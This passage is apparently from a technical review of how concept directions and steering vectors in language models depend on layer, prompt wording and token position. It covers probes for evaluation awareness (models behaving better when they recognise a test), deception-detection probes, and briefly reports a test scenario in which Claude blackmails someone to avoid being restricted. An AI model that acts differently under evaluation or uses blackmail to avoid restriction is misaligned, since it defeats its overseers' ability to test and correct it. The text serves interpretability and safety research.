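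To find the zones, Henry's program locates the peaks in the curve of S and splits the model at the lowest point between each pair of neighbouring peaks. A zone's score increases with its peak height, coherence and width. Every layer belongs to a zone, and a single zone can span the whole model, as it does for causation in GPT-2-XL, where one zone covers all 48 layers.

Henry applied this to seven concepts (credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence) in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts for each concept, and the activations came from the last token. The models averaged 2.20 zones per concept, down from 3.4 in the first version. Credibility in GPT-2-XL, for example, has a small peak at layer 9 and a much larger one at layer 45, so a researcher who kept only the highest peak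 would miss the one at layer 9.

Where a concept had more than one peak, the vectors at the shallow and deep peaks had an average cosine of 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Henry compares this with about 0.02 for random directions and leaves open whether the peaks are separate representations or one direction that turns gradually. Gangloff's random sets of texts may be a stricter comparison. If any mean difference gradually changes direction over ten or so layers, two distant peaks will have a low cosine even when nothing specific to the concept happens between them.

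Henry published seven predictions of the wider theory before running the main analysis. Three failed and four remain unresolved. One failed prediction was that concepts would become readable in a similar order in different models. The median rank correlation with the average order was 0.05, though it rose to 0.43 when Henry took each concept's depth from its tallest peak instead of its highest-scoring zone. Another failed prediction was that vectors at shallow peaks would lie closer to the embeddings of related words than vectors at deep peaks, but the cosines were about 0.02 at both depths. This doesn't support the idea that shallow peaks are about words and deep ones about meaning, although a layer could respond to particular words without its vector pointing towards their embeddings.

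The texts also limit what we can conclude from the zones. For moral valence, the pairs mostly contrasted good with bad instead of moral content with its absence, so the curve describes a different concept from the one it is labeled with. In the companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry warns that a "best layer" may simply be the layer where the contrasting texts differ most in surface form.

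Henry's companion work also compared vectors taken at a zone's peak with vectors taken just after the zone ends, where the direction should have settled. The later vector was more precise in 341 of 493 trials, but it was more precise than a depth-matched control in only 263, close to half. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading deeper in the model, and locating the zone added little. The work's lasting contribution is its evidence that layer curves often have several peaks.

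### The most accurate layer and the most selective one

The accuracy peak is the layer where texts with the concept separate best from texts without it. The selectivity peak is the layer where the reading does best relative to a control. For example, a fear vector at layer 5 might separate fearful from neutral stories with an AUROC of 0.97, but "afraid" from "not afraid" with an AUROC of only 0.55. At layer 20, those AUROCs might be 0.95 and 0.90, making that layer far more selective though slightly less accurate on the stories.

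Subtracting a control's score can change which layer scores highest only if the control varies with depth. A word-count classifier has the same AUROC whichever layer we compare it with, so subtracting it lowers the whole curve equally. A fixed baseline like this still helps show which layers are worth considering. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses one for a probe that predicts from the prompt when a 70-billion-parameter model's response will derail. The probe's accuracy was 0.74 at layer 20 and 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. From layer 16 on, it beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. But the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model that had not produced the responses. So at layer 20 the probe detected little beyond what a much smaller model could extract from the prompt, which the shuffled-label comparison alone would not have shown.

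Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, compared the two kinds of peak for 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and pleasantness. At each layer of ten models, they trained a linear probe to predict human ratings or other measurements of about 4,000 words. They scored the probe by R², the share of the variation it predicts on new words. They defined selectivity as this R² minus the R² of a probe trained on shuffled values, which is closer to Hewitt and Liang's measure than to selectivity between concepts.

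Five of the models were encoders, which process a whole text at once and don't generate the next word. In these, the last fifth of the layers contained 29.7% of the accuracy peaks but only 7.4% of the selectivity peaks. In the five text-generating models, the last fifth contained less than 1% of either. The choice of measure therefore mattered greatly for the late layers of encoders, but hardly at all for those of the text-generating models, which are the ones people steer.

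Even the encoder result needs careful interpretation, because R² on new words can be negative. With shuffled values, it ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. A layer with an R² of 0.50 on real values and −0.30 on shuffled values has a selectivity of 0.80, while a layer with 0.60 and −0.05 has a selectivity of only 0.65. The first layer has higher selectivity because its probe did worse on shuffled values, which may reflect overfitting more than what the layer represents.

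A firmer result is that selectivity peaks at different depths for different properties. In both types of model, it tended to peak early for word frequency and later for pleasantness and concreteness. The peaks were also broad. When Tikhomirova and Wulff took activations from words in sentences, selectivity stayed at 80% to 90% of its maximum through large parts of the network.

### Choosing from a nearly flat curve

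When many layers have similar AUROCs, which one scores highest is partly a matter of chance. Suppose two layers have true AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.76, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.01. The worse layer will score higher about 24% of the time. If 20 layers are equally good, each has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest, and the highest estimate will be too high by almost 0.02 on average. Using the same texts at every layer correlates the errors, which reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them. When Gangloff recomputed the AUROC curve on random halves of the texts, the peak in the 32-billion-parameter model moved between layers 24 and 60.

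Choosing the best layer and reporting its accuracy on the same data usually inflates that accuracy only slightly. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measures the inflation by choosing the layer on two-thirds of the words and testing on the remaining third. Compared with this method, taking the highest accuracy across layers inflated the result by only 0.001 to 0.019. A more serious mistake is to treat the most accurate layer as the place where the model represents the concept.

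Comparing scores across layers doesn't always help in choosing one. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a mean difference separates reasoning from memorisation with an AUROC of about 0.992 at the first layer and 1 from about layer 18 of 28. Every layer scores well, and such a high score at the first layer suggests that the two groups of texts differ in their wording. Texts that are harder to separate would be more useful here than a finer comparison of layers.

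It is therefore better to report the whole curve with its uncertainty than a single best layer. To estimate the uncertainty, one can resample the texts many times, each time rebuilding the vectors and recomputing the AUROC at every layer. Texts on the same topic should stay together in each resample, because they are not independent. The same resamples give an interval for the difference between any two layers, which is more informative than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. The graph should also show the curves for the controls.

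A user who needs one layer can fix it in advance, for example two-thirds of the way through the model, and use the curve to check that it lies on the plateau. Alternatively, they can choose the layer using separate data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) does this by cross-validated AUROC, but finds that the best layer for steering can come well before the best one for detection.

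A layer chosen from a curve of scores by layer is valid only for the token position where those scores were measured. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests directions that separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, read at the last token of the prompt. In five models, the AUROC peaked between the middle and the end of the network. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the direction worked only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, so for that model the paper also reports scores averaged over all the tokens in the prompt.

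## How the wording of the prompt changes the direction

To build a direction for evaluation awareness, researchers need prompts that tell the model it is being tested. They might write that the model is competing on a leaderboard or that supervisors are watching the conversation. The difference-of-means formula doesn't determine which wording to use, and the choice can reverse a conclusion about which models are more aware.

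### Two studies with opposite trends

A model that recognises a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use (deployment), which would make safety tests misleading. Researchers have therefore asked whether larger models are better at telling tests from deployment.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that later studies adopted. Its prompts ask questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" and end with one of two answer letters. The direction is the difference between the mean activation at letters that indicate a test and the mean activation at letters that indicate deployment. The paper evaluates this direction on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has 200 prompts for each situation.

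Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each model by how far its AUROC was from 0.5 at its best layer, so 0 is guessing and 0.5 is perfect. The score rose with model size. They left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, and suspected that those models had been trained on test questions.

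Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models, including six from the Qwen 2.5 family, and found no such rise. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.586 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Across all 11 models, the correlation between the best AUROC and the logarithm of model size was about −0.55, compared with +0.60 for Chaudhary and colleagues' models. The best layer also tended to be earlier in larger models. It was 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 3% of the way through the 32-billion-parameter one.

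### Thirty-six versions of one contrast

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested whether wording alone could produce opposite trends. Noël put the same task texts inside six descriptions of a test, such as a benchmark, a certification and a trial monitored by supervisors, and six descriptions of deployment, such as a private chat. Building a direction for each pair of test and deployment descriptions gave 36 directions per model at each layer.

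The table shows three of these combinations for four Qwen 2.5 models, scored on the same 400 prompts as before. All three use the monitored trial as the test, so only the description of deployment changes.

| Description of deployment | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
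| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 combinations, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Every description of a test produced both positive and negative correlations, depending on which description of deployment Noël paired it with.

Four models are very few for a correlation. If we drew four scores at random from the same Gaussian distribution, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, so such a wide range is unsurprising if size has no consistent effect. Both published correlations fall within this range, which includes almost every possible correlation.

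The repeatability of the trends is better evidence. Noël split the test prompts into random halves and measured on each half how steeply the score rose or fell with model size. The slopes for the 36 combinations had a correlation of 0.78 between halves, which implies a reliability of about 0.87 for the full set. The choice of test prompts therefore can't explain most of the differences between wordings. The slopes could still be peculiar to these four models, since both halves used them.

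Noël concludes that wording explains why the two published studies disagree. The experiment shows that wording could cause such a disagreement, but both studies used the same 203 pairs from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues. The two studies tested different models, which may be the simpler explanation.

The wording of the instructions around those pairs could still have contributed. According to the blog post *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, Chaudhary and colleagues told the models to guess whether each text came from testing or deployment, both when building the direction and when scoring it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues did so only when building it. In the post's own experiments, adding this instruction while building the direction lowered the AUROC for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and raised it for a 4-billion-parameter one.

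### How far apart the directions are

Noël also compared the directions with each other in ten models from four families. Directions built with the same descriptions but different task texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those built with different combinations of descriptions averaged 0.37. The average for different combinations was still only 0.35 when activations were taken from the last token instead of averaged over the prompt, so the number of extra words in the descriptions doesn't explain the gap.

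Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a part that all 36 share, 40% to the description of the test, and 32% to the description of deployment. If these parts are independent, two directions have a cosine of about 0.67 when they share a test description, 0.59 when they share a deployment description, and 0.27 when they share neither. The average over all possible pairs is then 0.37, the same as the reported average. The reported average therefore probably overstates the similarity between wordings that share neither description.

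The cosine of 0.9995 depends on using each task text in both conditions, which cancels most of the text's effect. With this design, a single text is enough to recover the direction with a cosine of 0.99. The questions in the pairs that Manek released vary much more. When Noël repeated the measurement on those pairs, one pair gave a cosine of only 0.14, while two halves of the set agreed at 0.93. More examples therefore help with data like this, but they don't remove the effect of wording that all the examples share.

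### Why more test prompts do not help

Noël uses generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to measure the problem. Suppose several teachers grade essays by the same students and disagree about who writes best. Asking one teacher to grade more essays gives a more precise record of that teacher's opinion, but a fairer ranking of the students requires more teachers. In this analogy, the students stand for the models, the teachers for the wordings and the essays for the sets of test items.

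For a design with k wordings and n item sets, the generalizability coefficient is

Eρ² = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between the models' average scores over all possible wordings and items. W measures how much the differences between models change with the wording, I measures how much they change with the items, and R is the remaining variation. If the coefficient is near 1, another study with new wordings and items would rank the models in much the same way, but the ranking would be mostly luck if it is near 0.

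Noël's results for Qwen 2.5 imply values of roughly W = 46, I = 3.4 and R = 5 if we set M to 1. The formula then gives:

| Wordings | Item sets | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.020 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |

Adding items shrinks I/n and R/(kn) but leaves W untouched, and W is by far the largest term. Adding wordings shrinks W/k.

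Differences between models account for only 0.8% of the total variance in scores. The total also includes effects that are the same for every model, such as a wording that raises all the scores. The formula leaves these effects out because they don't change the ranking.

With four item sets, no number of wordings can bring reliability up to 0.80, a common standard. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would be enough if the models truly differed as much as their published scores, which span 0.102. But when Noël averaged each model's score over the 36 combinations, the span was only 0.023, so much of the published difference may come from wording. The 36 combinations also provide less information than 36 independent wordings would, because they reuse six descriptions on each side. Ignoring this reuse more than doubles the coefficient for the full design.

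A low coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that the method is bad. The four Qwen 2.5 models may simply be about equally good at recognising tests, in which case there is little to rank. Noël therefore repeated the experiment on two other families:

| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Positive correlations | Variance due to the model | Coefficient for one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
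| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.62 to +1.00 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.84 to +1.00 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The coefficient for Qwen 2.5 is slightly lower than before because Noël recalculated it using the same method for all three families. In each family, the wording changes the differences between models more than the items do, and one wording is not enough to rank the models reliably. The severity of the problem varies greatly, though. In OLMo-2, the score rises with model size in five of six combinations, and ten wordings would bring the coefficient to 0.80. None of these estimates is precise, because each family has only four to six models.

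The results also depend on the descriptions Noël chose. These differ in meaning as well as phrasing: a leaderboard and a monitored trial are different situations, and a model might represent them differently for that reason. Testing several paraphrases of each situation would show how much phrasing matters by itself.

### Format as a giveaway

In the Situational Awareness Dataset, the testing prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël found that a word-count classifier separates the two with an AUROC of 0.993, with words such as "choices" indicating testing and words such as "write" and "message" indicating deployment. A direction could therefore score well by responding to the format of a prompt rather than to whether it is a test.

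In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found that probes rely on format. A probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats classified 94.5% of user requests as tests after Devbunova rewrote them in benchmark format. Rewriting requests in formal language without changing their format had almost no effect. Training a probe on tests and user requests, each in both benchmark and chat format, cut the error to 7.2%. However, that probe may partly detect where the prompts came from, because the prompts used to train and evaluate it came from the same four sources.

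The same problem could affect newer work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* contrasts user chats with benchmark prompts and finds that a base model separates them before any training as a chat assistant. A direction that detected only the prompts' format would probably separate them too.

Keeping the format fixed gives better evidence that models represent the situation itself. The LessWrong post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a mean difference built from pairs that differ only in a short phrase. At layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, it reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions with the original phrases, but only 0.64 with new phrases, no better than the controls. At layer 8, it reached 0.91 with new phrases. These are preliminary results from one model, but they suggest choosing the layer by testing on wordings that were not used to build the direction.

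### How well a meaningless direction scores

Noël applied the earlier idea of a shuffled-label control to the pairs Manek had released. Randomly swapping the two sides of some pairs before averaging gives a direction that no longer represents the contrast. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for four Qwen 2.5 models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, while the shuffled directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format.

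One reason is that the score uses the best of 24 to 36 layers and ignores the sign of the direction, which raises the scores random directions get by chance. Another is that the two groups of test prompts differ in many ways, so even a random direction picks up some of the difference. Along a random direction, the gap between the group means relative to the spread within the groups is typically about S, the separation measure from Henry's work on layers. Noël's version of this calculation predicts an AUROC of 0.57 at a single layer, close to the observed average of 0.60.

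A score should therefore be well above the shuffled average before we treat it as evidence. Noël set the threshold at two standard deviations above that average. One of the four models passed with one prompt format, and two others passed with the other format. Manek's released code contains both formats but doesn't record which one produced the published scores. Shuffled directions also did well for refusal. Across both concepts, only 3 of 11 model-concept pairs passed.

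Other small choices also affect the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single component. At one point in Noël's project, a change in the invisible line-ending characters reversed the sign of a main result.

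### Which published claim survives

Noël finds that Manek's evidence can't establish a shift in the best layer. Resampling the items moved the best layer across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and 83% in the most extreme case. The curves are nearly flat at the top, like Gangloff's. Evaluation awareness may still become readable earlier in larger models, but the position of the peak is too unstable to show it.

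Chaudhary and colleagues' claim that scores rise with model size still holds. Taking the best of many layers raises every score somewhat, but subtracting this advantage lowers the correlation between score and size only from +0.60 to +0.56. This test is limited because it doesn't vary the prompt wording or the labels, which would require running all 15 models again, including one with 70 billion parameters.

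There are other reasons to be cautious about the trend. Chaudhary and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B scored much higher with its default chat template, the standard text that marks each speaker's turn, than with two alternatives. Their reason for excluding Qwen is also uncertain. If those models had seen the test questions in training, the small ones should score unusually high under any wording, but Noël found that small Qwen 2.5 models outscored large ones in only 18 of the 36 combinations. Noël also reports that two of the released score files appear to have layers and items swapped, and that whether the published size trend is positive or negative depends on which arrangement is correct. Neither group appears to have published a reply.

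### Truth, deception and other concepts

Work on truth directions suggests that the task a prompt sets matters more than its exact phrasing. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France," presented either alone or after a question asking whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the two resulting directions were almost at right angles, but differently worded questions about correctness gave closely aligned directions.

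In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma 2 9B, each to distinguish activations under an instruction to be honest from activations under an instruction to deceive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes detected deception, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts in the training examples. In Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%. The figure for layers may be low partly because they compared so few, only three in Gemma.

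Many of these instructions deliberately described different kinds of deception, such as white lies and concealment, so the 70.6% isn't due to phrasing alone. On a dataset about lying under pressure, general instructions about honesty gave an AUROC of 0.37, while instructions about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.70. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that users should choose instructions that match the kind of deception they want to detect.

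Some directions agree across prompts. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors that represent whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors built from three kinds of cue had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, but the vector built from a fourth kind was unrelated to them.

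Directions that point different ways can also have similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) rebuilt the vectors for Braun and colleagues' 36 behaviours from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, examples and a supplied answer. Cosines between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no type steered clearly better on average. A low cosine is therefore a reason to compare two directions' effects, but it doesn't show that those effects will differ.

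### Averaging over wordings

A researcher who wants to compare models should write several descriptions of each side of the contrast, combine them in every possible way and score each direction separately. The average score gives a fairer comparison than the score from any one wording, but Noël recommends reporting all the scores so that readers can see how much they vary. The researcher should also report the scores of shuffled directions and details such as the tokens and layers used.

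A researcher who needs one direction could average the directions from all 36 combinations. If the parts that Noël identified are independent, averaging would raise the cosine with the part that all 36 share from about 0.53 for a single direction to about 0.83. The shared part could still contain a confound, such as a formal tone in every description of a test. Noël didn't test whether the averaged direction gives better readings, but one could check by leaving out one description at a time, averaging the remaining directions, and scoring the result on prompts that use the omitted description.

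## Which token and which speaker the activation comes from

The activation at a token holds information about the text so far and about the text to come. A fear vector and every reading made with it therefore depend on the tokens at which researchers record activations. In a conversation, the choice of token also determines whose fear the vector represents.

### What has been said and what comes next

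Activations mix information about earlier and upcoming text because the model uses them in two ways. It predicts the next token from the last layer's activation at the current token, so that activation must contain information about what comes next. Later tokens also draw on earlier activations through attention, so it is useful for each activation to contain information about the text before it.

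Probes trained on the same label can detect different things depending on which token the activation comes from. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how well models follow instructions about length, uses probes to predict a reply's total length from a single activation. At the first token of the reply, almost nothing has been written, so a successful probe must be detecting a planned length. This works mainly in deeper layers, from around layer 10. At the last token, the total length is the length already written, and probes can predict it from layer 2 onward.

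Probes can predict the rest of a reply more accurately from some points in it than from others. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) applies probes at several points in a reply to predict features such as which animal a story will be about. Accuracy is high at the start, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. The probes came from an earlier experiment, so accuracy may fall partly because the information has moved to a different direction.

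In a story about fear, the text before and after a given token is usually fearful, so a vector averaged over the story's tokens can't separate the emotion of the text so far from the emotion of the text to come. Separating them requires texts in which they differ, such as a conversation where a panicking user gets a calm reply.

### The tokens between two turns

A chat template puts extra tokens between the user's turn and the assistant's. These tokens are a natural place to read what the model is about to do, since they come after the whole request and before any of the reply.

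*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of template tokens differs between models, which can change the best position for building a vector. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that a fixed position often landed on padding or on the end-of-sequence token, so it instead located the closing parenthesis after the answer letter in each model.

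Even nearby template tokens can give very different results. The assistant's header consists of an opening marker, the word "assistant" and a closing marker. When Davarmanesh and colleagues steered a model towards various moods, they succeeded about 73% of the time with vectors from the opening marker and 99% with vectors from the closing marker.

Averaging activations over all the tokens sometimes works better than using a single token. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) finds this for vectors that represent the language of a text. Every word of a French text is evidence that it is French, but the last token may be only a full stop.

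The highest-scoring token may not express the concept. In Hollowell's replication of the emotion vectors, at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that structure the text and carry no concept of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

### The colon after "Assistant"

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one we would expect in Claude's reply. In one, a user who has not slept for 24 hours cheerfully plans to drive through the night. Emotion readings at the punctuation near the end of the message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the colon after "Assistant". The "loving" reading was higher at the colon for all eight messages.

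They then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon correlated with that average at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The reading at the colon therefore gives an indication of the reply's emotional tone before Claude has written any of it.

Eight messages are too few for a precise estimate, and both sets of readings came from the same vectors, with no independent judge of tone. The correlation may also overstate how much information the colon carries about a particular reply. It probably pools all the emotions. If so, a "loving" reading that is high on every token of Claude's turn would raise the correlation even if the colon carried no information specific to the message. Computing the correlation separately for each emotion would remove this effect but would require many more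 messages.

A test of harmful behaviour gives some independent support. In six versions of a scenario where Claude can blackmail someone to avoid being restricted, the "desperate" reading at the colon tended to be higher for versions that led to blackmail more often. But the same was true of readings on the prompt itself, so this information was not unique to the colon.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

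These results suggest that an emotion vector follows whoever is speaking. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a random emotion. They then built four vectors for every emotion, depending on whose emotion defined the group and whose turns supplied the activations:

| | Activations from the human's turns | Activations from the assistant's turns |
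|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The random assignment prevents the human's emotion from being confounded with the assistant's. Dialogues with a frightened human include assistants with every emotion, so the assistant's emotion should largely cancel when we subtract the average over all emotions.

The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion were highly similar, as were the two other-speaker vectors. But the present-speaker vectors were nearly orthogonal to the other-speaker vectors, even when both came from the same tokens. The vectors built from stories were closer to the present-speaker vectors.

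Neither kind of vector is specific to the user or to Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues got very similar vectors when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, and framing the dialogue as a story told by the assistant made little difference. They could not rule out that Claude has a separate representation of its own emotions that their method missed.

The right vector to use depends as much on whose turn the activation comes from as on the emotion. Suppose the current speaker's fear lies along (1,0) and the other speaker's fear along (0,1). When Claude replies calmly to a frightened user, the activation on Claude's turn might be (0,1). The story vector points roughly along (1,0), so its reading would be near zero even though the model still represents the user's fear. Reading that fear during Claude's turn requires the other-speaker vector.

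The other-speaker vectors also seem to contain a reaction to the other person. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude's reply to "Hi, Claude." with each kind of vector. The present-speaker vector for "afraid" produced a plea for help. The other-speaker vector for "afraid" produced reassurance, and the one for "angry" produced an apology. Each result is a single short sample, and several of the other samples made little sense.

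The directions of the vectors partly fit this interpretation. The other-speaker vector for "angry" is closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry" (cosine 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). But the vector for "nervous" is closest to "impatient" and "grumpy", which would be poor responses to a nervous person. Across all the emotions, intense emotions in one speaker tended to go with milder ones in the other (correlation −0.47), while pleasantness was almost uncorrelated between speakers (0.07). Sofroniew and colleagues warn that part of this could come from the dialogues, because Claude wrote them and may have followed its instructions more faithfully when the two assigned emotions made a natural pair.

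### The search for a lasting emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that would track a character's emotion at every token, whether or not it affected the words at that moment. For example, a person who has had terrible news usually stays sad while talking about something else. They generated dialogues that began by describing a character's emotion, then had the character express it, hide it or talk about something unrelated. They trained a logistic regression classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character had, using activations from the character's turns.

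| What the character does | Accuracy (chance is 0.07) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 0.71 |
| Hides the emotion | 0.76 |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 0.39 |
| Writes a story | 0.76 |
| Discusses other people | 0.83 |

These scores are weaker evidence for a lasting state than they appear, because the 10% of examples held out for testing came from the same generated dialogues as the training data. On a large collection of natural documents, readings along the classifier's directions were very low, and the highest-scoring passages contained little recognisable emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Accuracy was lowest for neutral topics, where a lasting state would be most useful because the words give the fewest clues.

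Models may still keep a record of a character's emotions despite this failure. The record may be nonlinear, or it may remain at earlier tokens until attention retrieves it. A model that can attend to the earlier bad news has less need to represent sadness at every later token.

The words at the chosen tokens can determine what a vector represents, even when the examples are grouped by something else. Sofroniew and colleagues computed mean differences from dialogues in which a speaker hides one emotion behind another, grouping the dialogues by the hidden emotion. The resulting vectors had little in common with the story vectors for the same emotions. The hidden-anger vector activated on statements such as "I am not angry", and adding the hidden-fear vector made a threatened character deny being afraid. The vectors represented the denial expressed in the speakers' words rather than the concealed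 emotion.

### Before the behaviour or after it

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering vectors work better when they are built from activations just before the desired behaviour than from text that already shows it.

They tested 20 targets in four families: mentioning things such as coffee or dogs, adopting a style or mood, refusing to answer, and talking nonsense. Each vector came from 16 example texts. For the emoji style, the prompt asked for answers full of emojis and then posed a question, and the answer was full of emojis. They built vectors from the prompt, the answer, or both, using either the last token's activation or the average over tokens. They then added each vector while the model answered unrelated questions. Another language model judged whether each answer showed the target and was still readable.

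| Text | Reading | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt | Average | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer | Average | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

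Each success rate is an average over four or five ways of turning activations into a vector, including the mean difference, with the four families weighted equally. Taking activations from the last token of the prompt worked best overall, and averaging them over the answer worked worst, even though only the answer shows the target throughout.

These are each method's best rates over a grid of layers and steering strengths, so a user who had to choose settings in advance would probably do worse. The gap between the top and bottom rows remained when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, with the last token of the prompt beating the answer average by 20 to 29 percentage points. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. With a different judging model, the rate for the answer average on Gemma rose from 0.281 to 0.685, still below the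 0.879 for the last token of the prompt.

The results for the mean difference alone, which Ye and colleagues give for Gemma, are less clear-cut:

| Text | Reading | Style | Things | Nonsense | Refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Last token | 0.934 | 0.709 | 0.886 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Prompt | Average | 0.954 | 0.611 | 0.957 | 0.050 | 0.643 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.690 | 0.847 | 0.971 | 0.037 | 0.637 |
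| Prompt and answer | Average | 0.969 | 0.742 | 0.957 | 0.475 | 0.786 |
| Answer | Last token | 0.789 | 0.314 | 0.257 | 0.625 | 0.496 |
| Answer | Average | 0.670 | 0.185 | 0.014 | 0.425 | 0.324 |

Here, averaging over the prompt and answer slightly beats the last token of the prompt. Refusal also accounts for the last token's whole advantage over the prompt's average, since both would score 0.84 if refusal were excluded. So the best token depends on the behaviour, and for styles the top three choices perform similarly. Ye and colleagues note that a 2025 study of personality traits by Runjin Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion.

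### Is it the timing or the instruction?

Only the prompts contain an explicit instruction, so their advantage over the bare answers could come from the instruction rather than from the moment of reading. A second set of prompts helps separate these explanations. Each stops just before the target word, as in "Before bed, I like to settle down with my" when the concept is dogs. Some begin with an instruction to mention dogs, some with three example answers that mention dogs, and some with both.

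With both the instruction and the examples, the success rates were 0.39 for Llama, 0.64 for Qwen and 0.63 for Gemma, better than any row of the first table. With the instruction alone, they were 0.34, 0.56 and 0.56. With the examples alone, they fell to 0.16, 0.20 and 0.28, which is barely above the answer average for Llama and Qwen and equal to it for Gemma. Ye and colleagues suggest that examples may not reliably prepare the model to produce the target. Another possibility is that much of the useful signal comes from the instruction, so reading the activation just before the behaviour is not enough without it.

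In the behaviours tested so far, the model is often still showing the target behaviour as it writes its answer. Halfway through a cheerful reply, for example, it has written cheerful text and is about to write more, which could explain why averages that include the answer sometimes work. Ye and colleagues therefore used 16 tasks with one-word answers, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, where the model has finished the task once it has answered.

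Vectors from just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included it, and this time examples alone were enough. Outputs were scored by whether they matched the correct answer, so no judging model was needed. However, the two kinds of vectors differed in more than timing, because the texts with the answer contained only one pair of words, with no instruction or further examples. A stricter test would add the answer to the fuller prompts and read the activation at the next token.

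Ye and colleagues also tested whether answer-based vectors work because they share a component with vectors computed from activations before the behaviour. They found the first principal component of the differences in those earlier activations and removed the part of each answer-based vector that lay along that direction.

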